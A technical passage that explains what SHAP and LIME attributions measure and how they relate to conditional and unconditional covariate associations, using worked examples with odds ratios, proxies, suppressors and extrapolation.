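# SHAP and LIME as estimators of covariate associations, and their uncertainty

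## What do SHAP and LIME compute, and what is a covariate association?

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) are methods for explaining the predictions of a machine-learning model. Each takes a trained model and a case the model has scored, and gives every covariate a number, called its attribution, meant to express how much that covariate contributed to the score. A covariate is an input variable such as age or income; machine-learning papers mostly call it a "feature". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. Neither paper proposed its method as a way to measure how covariates relate to outcomes in the world, although Lundberg and Lee remark in their opening lines that interpreting a model also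 helps people understand the process it models.

Applied researchers usually fit a flexible classifier to a table of covariates and yes/no outcomes, check its accuracy on cases held back from training, then run SHAP or LIME on it and read the plot. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) followed this routine in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, using simulated data about who downloads a mobile app. They generated 5,000 people with ten covariates, including income, age, peer influence and privacy concern. They then trained XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and it got about 72% of the held-out cases right.

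Researchers usually show the SHAP values for such a model in a beeswarm plot, with a row for each covariate and a dot for each person. A dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value and its colour shows the value of the covariate. They read the direction of an association from where the dots of each colour fall. If the dots for people under strong peer influence are on the right, strong peer influence went with higher predicted chances of a download. They read the strength from the dots' average distance from zero, and by that measure peer influence ranked first among the covariates in the simulated data.

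All of this concerns the classifier. "Peer influence raises the predicted chance of a download" describes XGBoost's predictions. It is easy to move from this to a claim about people without noticing, such as "people under more peer influence are more likely to download the app." Wang and colleagues found this step in 42.5% of the 181 business papers they reviewed. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the problem to the explanations themselves, which often don't mean what they seem to mean. They want anyone who supplies an explanation to state what readers can and cannot conclude from it.

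Y is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and X is the set of covariates. The data-generating process, the unknown mechanism that produces X and Y, determines the true probability that Y = 1 for each combination of covariate values. Statisticians call this probability, as a function of the covariates, the regression function. The fitted model f only approximates this function, from a finite sample. An attribution describes f, whereas an association between a covariate and the outcome is a property of the data-generating process and exists whether or not anyone fits a model.

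An example from the LIME paper shows why someone would want to know about f itself. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The attribution was therefore right about the model, and the model had learned a real regularity in the collection. The explanation was useful for finding a flaw in the classifier, but it provided no evidence about atheism.

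### Two kinds of association

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the two kinds of association that matter here. A covariate has an unconditional association with the outcome if knowing it alone helps to predict the outcome. It has a conditional association if it still helps when all the other covariates are already known. The paper's example is a doctor who has measurements of several biomarkers and a diagnosis. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, which is an unconditional question, or whether a particular biomarker is worth measuring when the others have already been measured, which is a conditional one.

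Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the definitions exact by stating what it means for each kind of relevance to be zero. They use mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, which equals zero exactly when the two are independent:

- no unconditional association: I(Xⱼ ; Y) = 0
- no conditional association: I(Xⱼ ; Y | X₋ⱼ) = 0, where X₋ⱼ stands for all covariates except the j-th
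- no role in the model: f(x) stays the same whatever value xⱼ takes

The last line does not involve Y or any distribution. Raskutti and colleagues treat these as separate scientific questions rather than competing estimates of a single hidden quantity called importance. They warn against benchmarking two methods against each other unless both define zero importance by the same condition.

Neither conditional nor unconditional association implies the other, as Ewald and colleagues show with two examples. In the first, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips, and Y is their exclusive-or, so Y equals 1 when exactly one of the coins shows 1. If we learn that X₁ = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is still one half, because Y is then 1 if X₂ = 0 and 0 if X₂ = 1. Neither covariate alone gives any information about Y. But if we already know X₂, learning X₁ tells us Y exactly. Both covariates therefore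 have the strongest possible conditional association with Y, even though they have no unconditional association with it.

In the second example, X₂ has an unconditional association with Y but no conditional one. Y equals X₁, a normally distributed variable, and X₂ is X₁ plus a small random error. X₂ alone predicts Y very well, with a correlation above 0.95, but all its information about Y comes from X₁, so it adds none once X₁ is known. The same argument applies if Y is binary and records only whether X₁ is positive.

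The noisy copy also shows that a conditional association depends on which other covariates are conditioned on. Suppose a third covariate, X₃, is independent of X₁, X₂ and the outcome. X₂ is still informative about the outcome given X₃ alone, but not given X₁. A report that a covariate "matters after adjustment" is therefore incomplete unless it names the covariates adjusted for. Ewald and colleagues also conclude that no single importance score can give insight into more than one type of association at once, and this applies to SHAP too.

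Neither kind of association is a causal effect, which is how the outcome would change if someone intervened to set the covariate to a different value. Ewald and colleagues point out that symptoms are associated with a disease, but treating the symptoms does not change the disease.

### Estimands, coverage and the odds ratio

Calling a number from a sample an "estimate" of an association requires specifying the population quantity it is meant to approximate, which is called the estimand. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) defines the standard measures for evaluating estimates of the estimand, all of which assume that the sample could be drawn many times. Bias is the average of the estimates over those repetitions minus the estimand. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates across repetitions. Coverage is the share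 of repetitions in which the confidence interval contains the estimand, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

An interval can have the wrong coverage because its width is wrong or because it is centered on the wrong value. More data won't fix the second problem. Suppose an estimator has a bias equal to one standard error, and its intervals have the right width for the sampling noise. A nominal 95% interval then covers the estimand about 83% of the time. With four times as much data, the standard error halves but the bias stays the same, so coverage drops to about 48%. Morris and colleagues describe such intervals as zeroing in on the wrong value. The same problem can arise when someone puts error bars on an attribution and reads it as an association, because the bars may be valid for a quantity other than that association.

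The classical summary of a conditional association with a yes/no outcome is the adjusted odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Logistic regression models the natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, as a constant plus a weighted sum of the covariates. If a covariate has weight w, its adjusted odds ratio is e^w, the factor by which the odds change when that covariate goes up by one unit and the others stay the same. The unadjusted odds ratio is just the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. For example, *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* compares the odds of completing college between the children of parents with and without a college degree.

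Sidebotham and Jones (2026), in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, show how far unadjusted and adjusted associations can differ. They simulated 400 patients on a heart-lung support machine after cardiac surgery, with chronic kidney disease more common among the older patients. The odds ratio for death associated with kidney disease was 2.03 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 3.16) without adjustment and 1.42 (0.88 to 2.30) after adjustment for age, sex and type of surgery. Part of the unadjusted association between kidney disease and death reflected age.

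The interval for kidney disease is compatible with no conditional association and also with a doubling of the odds. Sidebotham and Jones use the usual wording when they conclude that, according to the model, kidney disease is not an independent predictor, but the interval supports less than that. They had built the data so that patients with kidney disease died more often. The interval shows how uncertain the association remains with 400 patients, which a SHAP plot alone does not show.

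Adjustment can move an odds ratio even when the covariates are unrelated. Take two independent covariates, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 0 or 1 with probability one half, and suppose the true log-odds of the outcome are

log-odds = −1 + 2x₁ + x₂

The adjusted odds ratio is e², about 7.39, for x₁ and e, about 2.72, for x₂. Averaging the probabilities over x₂ gives an 80.6% chance of a yes when x₁ = 1 and 38.4% when x₁ = 0, so the unadjusted odds ratio for x₁ is 6.65. The two odds ratios for x₁ differ even though there is no confounding, and neither is a biased version of the other. The same thing happens in randomised trials, where, as Morris and colleagues say, the unadjusted and adjusted analyses target different estimands.

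The adjusted odds ratio summarises a conditional association under an assumption about the shape of the regression function, and it can miss the association when that assumption is wrong. In the exclusive-or example, a logistic regression with one term for each coin gives both coins an adjusted odds ratio of exactly 1, in the whole population and on average over samples, even though each coin is perfectly associated with the outcome given the other. The regression would also need a term for the product of the two coins. Flexible classifiers can find such patterns without the analyst having to specify them, which is a large part of the appeal of fitting one and explaining it afterwards.

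### SHAP

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how the members of a team should divide a payout when any subset of them could have earned something by themselves. Let v(S) be what the subset S earns, with d players in all. Player j's Shapley value is

φⱼ = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave j out. Each bracket is the gain when j joins the players in S, and the weights add up to 1. The formula has a simpler reading too: let the players enter a room in random order, note how much the payout rises at the moment j walks in, and average over all the orders. With ten players there are 512 such gains to average for each of them.

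Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing the payout satisfies four conditions. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, list them:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every subset get the same share.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
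- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two other games, each share is the same weighted sum of the shares in those games.

Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different set of conditions. "Local accuracy", their version of efficiency, requires the attributions and a baseline to add up to the prediction. "Missingness" requires an absent input to receive zero attribution. "Consistency" requires that if a model changes so that a covariate's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all these properties, and this uniqueness is much of the reason for SHAP's standing. But the conditions only govern how to split a chosen payout v, and don't require v to be related to the outcome Y.

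To turn a prediction into a game, the covariates become the players and v(S) becomes the prediction for a case x when only the covariates in S are known. Most models cannot score a case with blanks in it, so something has to fill them, and the two versions of SHAP part company here:

- Marginal SHAP: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X₋S) ]
- Conditional SHAP: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X₋S) | X_S = x_S ]

In both, x_S holds the known values and X₋S stands for random values of the absent covariates. Marginal SHAP, also called interventional SHAP, draws these random values from the whole population, regardless of the known values. In practice, it draws them from a set of cases called the background sample. Conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that share the known values. For example, if x_S includes an age of seven, marginal SHAP may fill in a mortgage and a university degree, but conditional SHAP will not, because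 it draws only from seven-year-olds.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), marginal SHAP measures how the prediction would change if one forced a covariate to its baseline value, while conditional SHAP measures how the expected prediction changes once one has observed the covariate. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the marginal version for nearly all uses, arguing that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management, objecting that the marginal version evaluates the model at combinations of values that never occur.

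Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, then replaced it with the marginal expectation as a computational shortcut, which is valid if the covariates are independent of each other. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the marginal version now dominates and that the most widely used software computes it. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the fast implementation for tree models, use it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Convenience must have helped, because the conditional version needs an estimate of how every possible subset of covariates depends on every other, which can be harder than fitting the classifier. Many published plots therefore show marginal SHAP without naming it, and the choice of version affects which association, if any, the values can track.

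We can work out the two-covariate example by hand. Suppose the fitted model equals the true log-odds, f(x) = −1 + 2x₁ + x₂, and a person has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. When a covariate is unknown, we replace it with its average, one half. The covariates are independent, so the two versions of SHAP agree.

| What is known | v(S), expected log-odds |
|---|---|
| nothing | −1 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | −1 + 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
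| x₂ = 1 | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 |
| both | −1 + 2 + 1 = 2 |

x₁ raises the value from 0.5 to 1.5 if it enters first and from 1 to 2 if it enters second. Its SHAP value is the average of these two gains, 1. For x₂, both gains are 0.5, so its SHAP value is 0.5. The baseline and the two SHAP values add up to the prediction, 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.

Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for linear models with independent covariates: the SHAP value of covariate j is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), its weight times its distance from its own average. For x₁ this is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, as before. (Their corollary gives the model's constant term as the baseline. Here this would be −1, and the total would come to 0.5 instead of 2. The baseline has to be the average prediction.)

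So the SHAP value of x₁ is 1, while the logistic regression coefficient is 2. The SHAP value measures how far this person's x₁ moves the prediction from the average. A person with x₁ = 0 has a SHAP value of −1, and the coefficient is the difference between the two values. Exponentiating the SHAP value of 1 gives 2.72 instead of the odds ratio, which is 7.39.

SHAP values also depend on the scale of the model's output. If f returns probabilities instead of log-odds, the same person has a baseline of 0.595 and SHAP values of 0.201 and 0.085, which add up to the predicted probability of 0.881. The SHAP value for x₁ is now about 2.4 times the value for x₂, whereas on the log-odds scale it was twice as large. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, the marginal SHAP values on the log-odds scale would still be 1 and 0.5, but the conditional values would both be 0.75.

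Each SHAP value applies to a single case. To rank covariates over a whole dataset, researchers usually take the mean absolute SHAP, which is the average size of a covariate's SHAP values, ignoring their signs. In the example, this is 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. The signs are dropped because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. The SHAP value of x₁ is +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half, so its mean is zero even though x₁ raises the odds more than sevenfold. Wang and colleagues give, as an example of a controversial claim in the literature, the advice to choose covariates with a positive mean SHAP value on the ground that they have positive effects. Neither covariate in the example would meet that criterion. Mean absolute SHAP can rank covariates, but it doesn't show whether each one is positively or negatively associated with the outcome.

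Whitehouse and colleagues also distinguish between applying the SHAP formula to the fitted model and applying it to the true regression function. The first result describes the model, while the second is a population quantity, an estimand whose unknown value a sample might help to estimate. Researchers who run SHAP on their classifier and read the output as a fact about the data are in effect using the first as what statisticians call a plug-in estimate of the second. Like any estimate, it has a bias and a standard error, which the software does not report.

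### LIME

LIME has no game behind it. It approximates the model near one case with something simple enough to read. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues develop in detail, the steps are these:

1. Take the case x and make many altered copies of it. For a text, each copy lacks some of the words; for an image, some patches turn grey.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the predicted probability of the class in question.
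3. Give each copy z a weight that falls with its distance from x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a measure of distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Choose at most K of the components, with a selection method called the lasso, and fit a weighted linear regression of the recorded probabilities on them.
5. Read the coefficients of this regression as the explanation.

The regression is the surrogate, g. In its general form, LIME picks the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). The first term is the weighted squared difference between the surrogate's outputs and the model's. The second is a penalty for complexity, which in the version above is infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients. For ordinary tabular data, the copies vary the covariates around the case. Wang and colleagues note that readers commonly take the resulting coefficients as approximate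 local marginal effects, meaning the change in the prediction as one covariate varies a little near the case. On that reading, a positive coefficient for peer influence would mean that slightly more peer influence raises this person's predicted chance of a download.

Step 4 looks much like a regression that a statistician might run to estimate an association, except that the dependent variable is the model's output for invented cases, not an observed outcome. Drawing more copies makes the surrogate's coefficients steadier, but it adds no information about Y, because LIME gets all its information about Y through f.

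The user must also choose the distance, the width σ, the number of copies and the limit K. Ribeiro and colleagues hold K constant and leave the question of how to vary it to later work. They also say that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and reporting this along with the coefficients.

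Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP produce explanations of the same form, a baseline plus one number for each component present. They also showed that a regression like LIME's returns exact Shapley values without the complexity penalty and with a particular formula in place of the distance weights. This is Kernel SHAP, their method for computing SHAP for any model. The formula gives the most weight to copies with nearly all components present or nearly all absent. LIME's own weights are a matter of judgement, and with them the coefficients need not add up to the prediction.

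On tabular data, SHAP and LIME values also have different units. Because the log-odds model is already linear, LIME's surrogate regression reproduces it when given the raw covariate values and no limit on the number of terms. LIME then returns the slopes 2 and 1 for every person, under any weighting. SHAP returns 1 and 0.5 for a person with both covariates equal to 1, and −1 and −0.5 for a person with both equal to 0.

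## If the model were perfect, which association would SHAP report?

A SHAP plot partly reflects the classifier's errors. To set these aside, suppose the model equals the regression function, so that it returns the true probability of a yes, or the true log odds, for every combination of covariate values. Its SHAP values are then properties of the population, and we can work out whether they match the unconditional association, the conditional one, or neither.

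### SHAP values and the adjusted odds ratio

The match is closest when the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the covariates, as in a logistic regression without product terms:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d

In a weighted sum, marginal SHAP's random draws for an unknown covariate amount to using its mean, μⱼ. When covariate j becomes known, its term changes from βⱼμⱼ to βⱼxⱼ and no other term moves. The gain is the same whichever covariates were known before, so averaging over all the orders leaves it unchanged:

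φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

This is Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for independent covariates. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) notes that for marginal SHAP the shortcut also holds when the covariates are correlated, because the random draws ignore the correlation.

If one person has xⱼ = a and another has xⱼ = b, the mean cancels and their SHAP values for the covariate differ by βⱼ(a − b). For a one-unit increase in xⱼ, the difference is βⱼ, the logarithm of the adjusted odds ratio. A plot of the covariate's SHAP values against its own values is therefore a straight line with slope βⱼ, and exponentiating the slope gives the adjusted odds ratio. If the covariate enters the log-odds through a curve, the plot has the same shape as that curve, shifted up or down.

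The global ranking does not keep this property, because mean absolute SHAP equals |βⱼ| times the covariate's average distance from its mean, and so also depends on how much the covariate varies. For a yes/no covariate that is present in a share p of people, the average distance is 2p(1 − p). An exposure with an odds ratio of 10 that affects 1% of people has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.046, while a covariate with an odds ratio of 1.5 that is present in half the population has 0.203 and ranks far above it. This order makes sense for comparing how much covariates move predictions across the population, but it is misleading about how strongly the exposure is associated with the outcome among those who have it.

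### Interactions, probabilities and omitted covariates

The correspondence with the odds ratio fails once covariates interact. Suppose x₁ matters only for people with x₂ = 1, who make up half the population:

log-odds = −1 + 2x₁x₂

The true odds ratio for x₁ is e², or 7.39, when x₂ = 1, and exactly 1 when x₂ = 0. SHAP averages two comparisons of x₁ = 1 with x₁ = 0. The log-odds differ by 1 in the comparison where x₂ is unknown, and by 2 (if x₂ = 1) or 0 (if x₂ = 0) in the one where it is known. The SHAP values therefore differ by 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and by 0.5 when x₂ = 0, which a reader would convert into odds ratios of 4.48 and 1.65. The SHAP values for x₁ vary even when x₂ = 0, where x₁ has no association with the outcome, because half of each value describes the population average instead of the person's own group.

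The exclusive-or of two fair coins shows the same averaging. The model returns the true probability, 0 or 1, and SHAP splits its difference from the baseline of one half equally between the coins. Each coin gets +0.25 or −0.25, so its mean absolute SHAP is 0.25 although it has no unconditional association with the outcome. In a beeswarm plot, both colours would appear on both sides of zero.

On the probability scale, interactions arise even when the log-odds are additive, because a given step in log-odds changes a probability less when the probability is already near 0 or 1. In the earlier example, log-odds = −1 + 2x₁ + x₂, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.269 to 0.731 when x₂ = 0, and from 0.500 to 0.881 when x₂ = 1. The SHAP value of x₁ rises by 0.442 in the first case and 0.401 in the second, while the adjusted odds ratio is 7.39 in both.

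A perfect model is also perfect only for the covariates it includes. Dropping x₂ from this example lowers the odds ratio for x₁ to its unadjusted value of 6.65, even though there is no confounding. This happens because averaging probabilities differs from averaging log-odds. Among people with x₁ = 1, the log-odds are 1 or 2, averaging 1.5, but the average probability is 0.806, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.42. Among people with x₁ = 0, the log-odds average −0.5, but the average probability corresponds to −0.47. Both values move towards zero, so the difference between the groups shrinks from 2 to 1.89.

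The shrinkage grows with the strength of the omitted covariate. If x₂ had a weight of 4 and the constant were −3, the adjusted odds ratio for x₁ would still be 7.39, but the unadjusted one would be 2.46. SHAP values on the log-odds scale are affected too, so two teams with perfect models but different sets of covariates can get different SHAP values for the same covariate. Average differences in probability are less affected. In the original example, the effect of x₁ on the probability averages 0.42 over the two values of x₂, and it is still 0.42 when x₂ is omitted.

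### Correlated covariates

In all these examples the covariates were independent, or the formula held regardless. Correlation is what separates the two versions of SHAP. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* contains a convenient case, with five standard normal covariates and

f = 2x₁ + x₃

where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8 and the other three covariates are independent of them and of each other. Two of those, x₄ and x₅, play no part in f, and both versions of SHAP give them zero. Let f be the true log-odds. Then x₂ is a proxy: it has an unconditional association with the outcome because it goes along with x₁, and no association once x₁ is known.

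A person with a given x₂ has an expected x₁ of 0.8x₂, so conditional SHAP predicts 1.6x₂ for the first term when only x₂ is known. Marginal SHAP ignores the correlation and predicts zero. Leaving out x₃, which contributes x₃ in every case, the payouts are:

| What is known | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2x₁ | 2x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.6x₂ |
| both | 2x₁ | 2x₁ |

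The marginal SHAP values are 2x₁ for x₁ and zero for x₂. In the conditional version, x₂ contributes 1.6x₂ if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its SHAP value is 0.8x₂. The value for x₁ is the remainder, 2x₁ − 0.8x₂. A plot of these values against x₁ would have an average slope of 1.36, compared with the true coefficient of 2. The plot for x₂ would have a slope of 0.8, although its adjusted log odds ratio is zero.

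The paper summarises importance over the population by variance. It asks how far the mean squared gap between the full prediction and the prediction from the known covariates falls when another covariate becomes known, and averages this over the orders. The term 2x₁ has variance 4:

- Marginal version: x₁ removes 4 whenever it enters and x₂ removes nothing, so the importances are 4 and 0.
- Conditional version: x₂ removes 0.8² × 4 = 2.56 if it enters first and 0 if it enters second, which averages 1.28. x₁ removes 4 or the remaining 1.44, which averages 2.72.

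Mean absolute SHAP shows the same split in different units. The marginal version gives 1.60 and 0, while the conditional version gives 1.15 and 0.64.

Conditional SHAP averages over conditioning sets, so it does not measure the unconditional association. Alone, x₂ accounts for 2.56 of the variance, but it accounts for none given x₁, and the figure of 1.28 is the average of these two values. With more covariates, the average would be over many more conditioning sets.

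Chen and colleagues show the effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index an importance of exactly zero. Including it in the conditional SHAP explanation gave it a share of the importance and reduced the other covariates' shares, even though the model had not changed.

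### Suppressor variables

A proxy has an unconditional association and no conditional one. A suppressor variable is the reverse: it is unrelated to the outcome on its own, yet improves prediction by cancelling noise in another covariate. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what a range of explanation methods return for an optimal classifier that uses one. The outcome z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the covariates are

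x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂

where η₁ and η₂ are normal noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Since x₂ contains only noise, it is independent of the outcome.

The noise in x₁ is partly predictable from x₂, however. The best guess of η₁ is c(s₁/s₂)x₂, and subtracting it from x₁ leaves z plus a smaller noise with variance s₁²(1 − c²). For two normal distributions centred on 1 and −1 with the same variance V, the log-odds at a point u are 2u/V. So the true log-odds are

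2[x₁ − c(s₁/s₂)x₂] / [s₁²(1 − c²)]

With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, this comes to 6.94x₁ − 7.03x₂. Wilming and colleagues rescale the weights so that their squares add up to one, which gives 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂, the suppressor. Adding the suppressor raises the accuracy of the best possible classifier from 87% with x₁ alone to 97%.

Both covariates have mean zero, so with the rescaled weights the marginal SHAP values are 0.70x₁ and −0.71x₂. The suppressor's mean absolute SHAP is 0.40, about half of the 0.79 for x₁. Wilming and colleagues warn that ranking covariates doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative covariate. But unlike a weight, mean absolute SHAP doesn't depend on a covariate's units of measurement, and by that measure the suppressor in this two-covariate model always ranks below x₁. With more covariates,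 it could still outrank those weakly associated with the outcome.

Conditional SHAP does not give zero either. If x₂ enters first, the expected value of x₁ cancels its contribution exactly and the prediction stays at the baseline, as it should for a covariate with no unconditional association. If x₁ is already known, learning x₂ does change the prediction. The SHAP value is half of that change:

φ₂ = ½ w₂ (x₂ − E[x₂ | x₁])

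where w₂ is the suppressor's weight. LIME, too, gives the suppressor a non-zero coefficient.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider this a failure. They propose that a non-zero importance should always indicate an unconditional statistical association between the covariate and the outcome, and they argue that scientific discovery depends on this. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age. If two people have the same reading, the older one is less far above the baseline for their age and gets the lower predicted risk. A reader of the SHAP plot might conclude that old age protects against the disease.

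But the suppressor has a conditional association with the outcome. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it allows a model to improve its predictions. Among people with the same blood pressure, the older ones are less likely to have the disease, and a logistic regression would also give age an adjusted odds ratio below 1. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) starts from the opposite requirement, that importance should be zero exactly when a covariate has no association with the outcome given all the others. By this standard, a method should assign importance to a suppressor but not to a covariate that is only a proxy for others.

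The suppressor result is therefore a valid objection to reading SHAP as an unconditional association, but not to reading it as a conditional one. A score of zero for age would mislead a clinician deciding whether to record it alongside blood pressure.

### What zero and non-zero values imply

The cases so far, each with a perfect model, compare as follows:

| Covariate | Unconditional association | Conditional association | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
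|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy (x₂ in 2x₁ + x₃) | yes | no | zero | non-zero |
| Suppressor | no | yes | non-zero | non-zero |
| Coin in the exclusive-or | no | yes | non-zero | non-zero |

The marginal column agrees with the conditional association, despite its name. For a yes/no outcome, a covariate has no conditional association exactly when the true probability stays the same as that covariate changes and the others are fixed. Then swapping its value never changes the model's output, so every gain in the Shapley average is zero.

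Reyero Lobo and colleagues apply this reasoning to SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which is related to SHAP but divides up the model's predictive accuracy instead of a single prediction. They conclude that marginal SAGE meets their requirement and conditional SAGE does not. Assuming independent covariates, Ewald and colleagues had linked marginal sampling to unconditional associations, but they had not settled what marginal SAGE values mean.

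Reyero Lobo and colleagues wrongly extend the result to the single term of marginal SAGE in which a covariate enters first. The exclusive-or is a counterexample, because each coin contributes nothing when it enters first, even though its conditional association is as strong as possible. The full average over orders does detect this association.

For conditional SAGE, Ewald and colleagues prove that a non-zero value from an optimal model implies that the covariate is associated with the outcome given some subset of the other covariates. The value does not identify the subset, which could contain none of the other covariates, all of them, or any number in between. If accuracy is measured by log loss, the usual penalty for predicted probabilities, a value of zero implies that the covariate has no association with the outcome given any subset.

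Someone who wants one particular association can use a single term of the Shapley sum. The gain from adding a covariate to an empty set reflects its unconditional association, and the gain from adding it to all the other covariates reflects its association conditional on them. For the proxy above, these two gains are 2.56 and 0. Their average, 1.28, shows only that at least one of them is positive.

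Whether conditional SHAP's payouts describe the outcome also depends on the scale. On the probability scale they do, because averaging the true probability over the unknown covariates, given the known ones, yields the true probability given the known ones. In the example with log-odds −1 + 2x₁ + x₂, the payouts when only x₁ is known are 0.806 for x₁ = 1 and 0.384 for x₁ = 0, which are the shares of people in those two groups with a yes. On the log-odds scale the payouts are 1.5 and −0.5, which differ from the log-odds of a yes in those groups.

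### Combinations that never occur

The agreement between marginal SHAP and conditional association is not guaranteed, because marginal SHAP may evaluate the model on people who cannot exist, like the seven-year-old with a mortgage. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column to measure its importance makes the model score pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

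The regression function is undefined for such combinations. There are no pregnant men, for example, so there is no true probability of a yes outcome among them. A model that equals the regression function wherever that function is defined could therefore return anything for a pregnant man, and marginal SHAP depends on what it returns.

Suppose half of a population are women, a tenth of the population is pregnant, and the true log-odds of the outcome are 1 for pregnant women and 0 for everyone else. One perfect model returns 1 for anyone who is pregnant, and another returns 1 for anyone who is both pregnant and female. The two models agree on everyone in the population. For a pregnant woman, the first model has marginal SHAP values of 0.9 for pregnancy and 0 for sex. The second has 0.65 for pregnancy and 0.25 for sex, because marginal SHAP also evaluates it on pregnant men, for whom it returns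 0. Yet sex has no association with the outcome among people with the same pregnancy status. Conditional SHAP gives 0.85 for pregnancy and 0.05 for sex under both models, because it uses only combinations of sex and pregnancy that occur in the population.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no covariate is an exact function of the others. Sex and pregnancy satisfy this assumption, but the second model still gives sex a non-zero value. Preventing this requires the stronger assumption that all the covariate combinations evaluated by marginal SHAP can occur.

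SHAP can also assign zero to a covariate that the model uses. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model for data that lie on a ring in the plane. The model's output varies with the first covariate, but that covariate's marginal SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring, because they chose the outputs off the ring so that the gains cancel. They also prove that if a covariate's SHAP value is zero at every combination of individually possible values, including combinations that never occur together, the model does not depend on that covariate. They therefore propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP. A zero then reliably shows that the model does not depend on the covariate, but the calculation relies more heavily on regions where the outcome has no distribution.

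Extrapolation is a practical problem for fitted models. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended only on x₁, with a second covariate correlated with x₁ at 0.9, and trained random forests on 200 points. The forests' predictions followed x₁ where there were data, but elsewhere they also varied with the irrelevant covariate. In a larger simulation, two correlated covariates ranked above three others with the same true coefficient in forests and neural networks. This did not happen in a linear regression, which extrapolated correctly because the true relationship was linear.

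Even when the model is linear, marginal SHAP can give nonzero values to covariates unrelated to the outcome if two of them are nearly identical. Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with pairwise interactions that explained 99.7% of the variance in new data. It contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, where x₂ was a near-copy of x₁ and neither was related to the outcome. In real data the two parts nearly cancel, so the term barely affects the prediction. But marginal SHAP evaluates each part separately, so x₁ receives 0.36 times its distance from its mean and x₂ receives −0.36 times its distance from its mean.

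*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) says that extrapolation errors affect all non-trivial variable-importance methods that permute values without restriction. It proposes three replacements that reduce or eliminate the extrapolation.

### The case for each version

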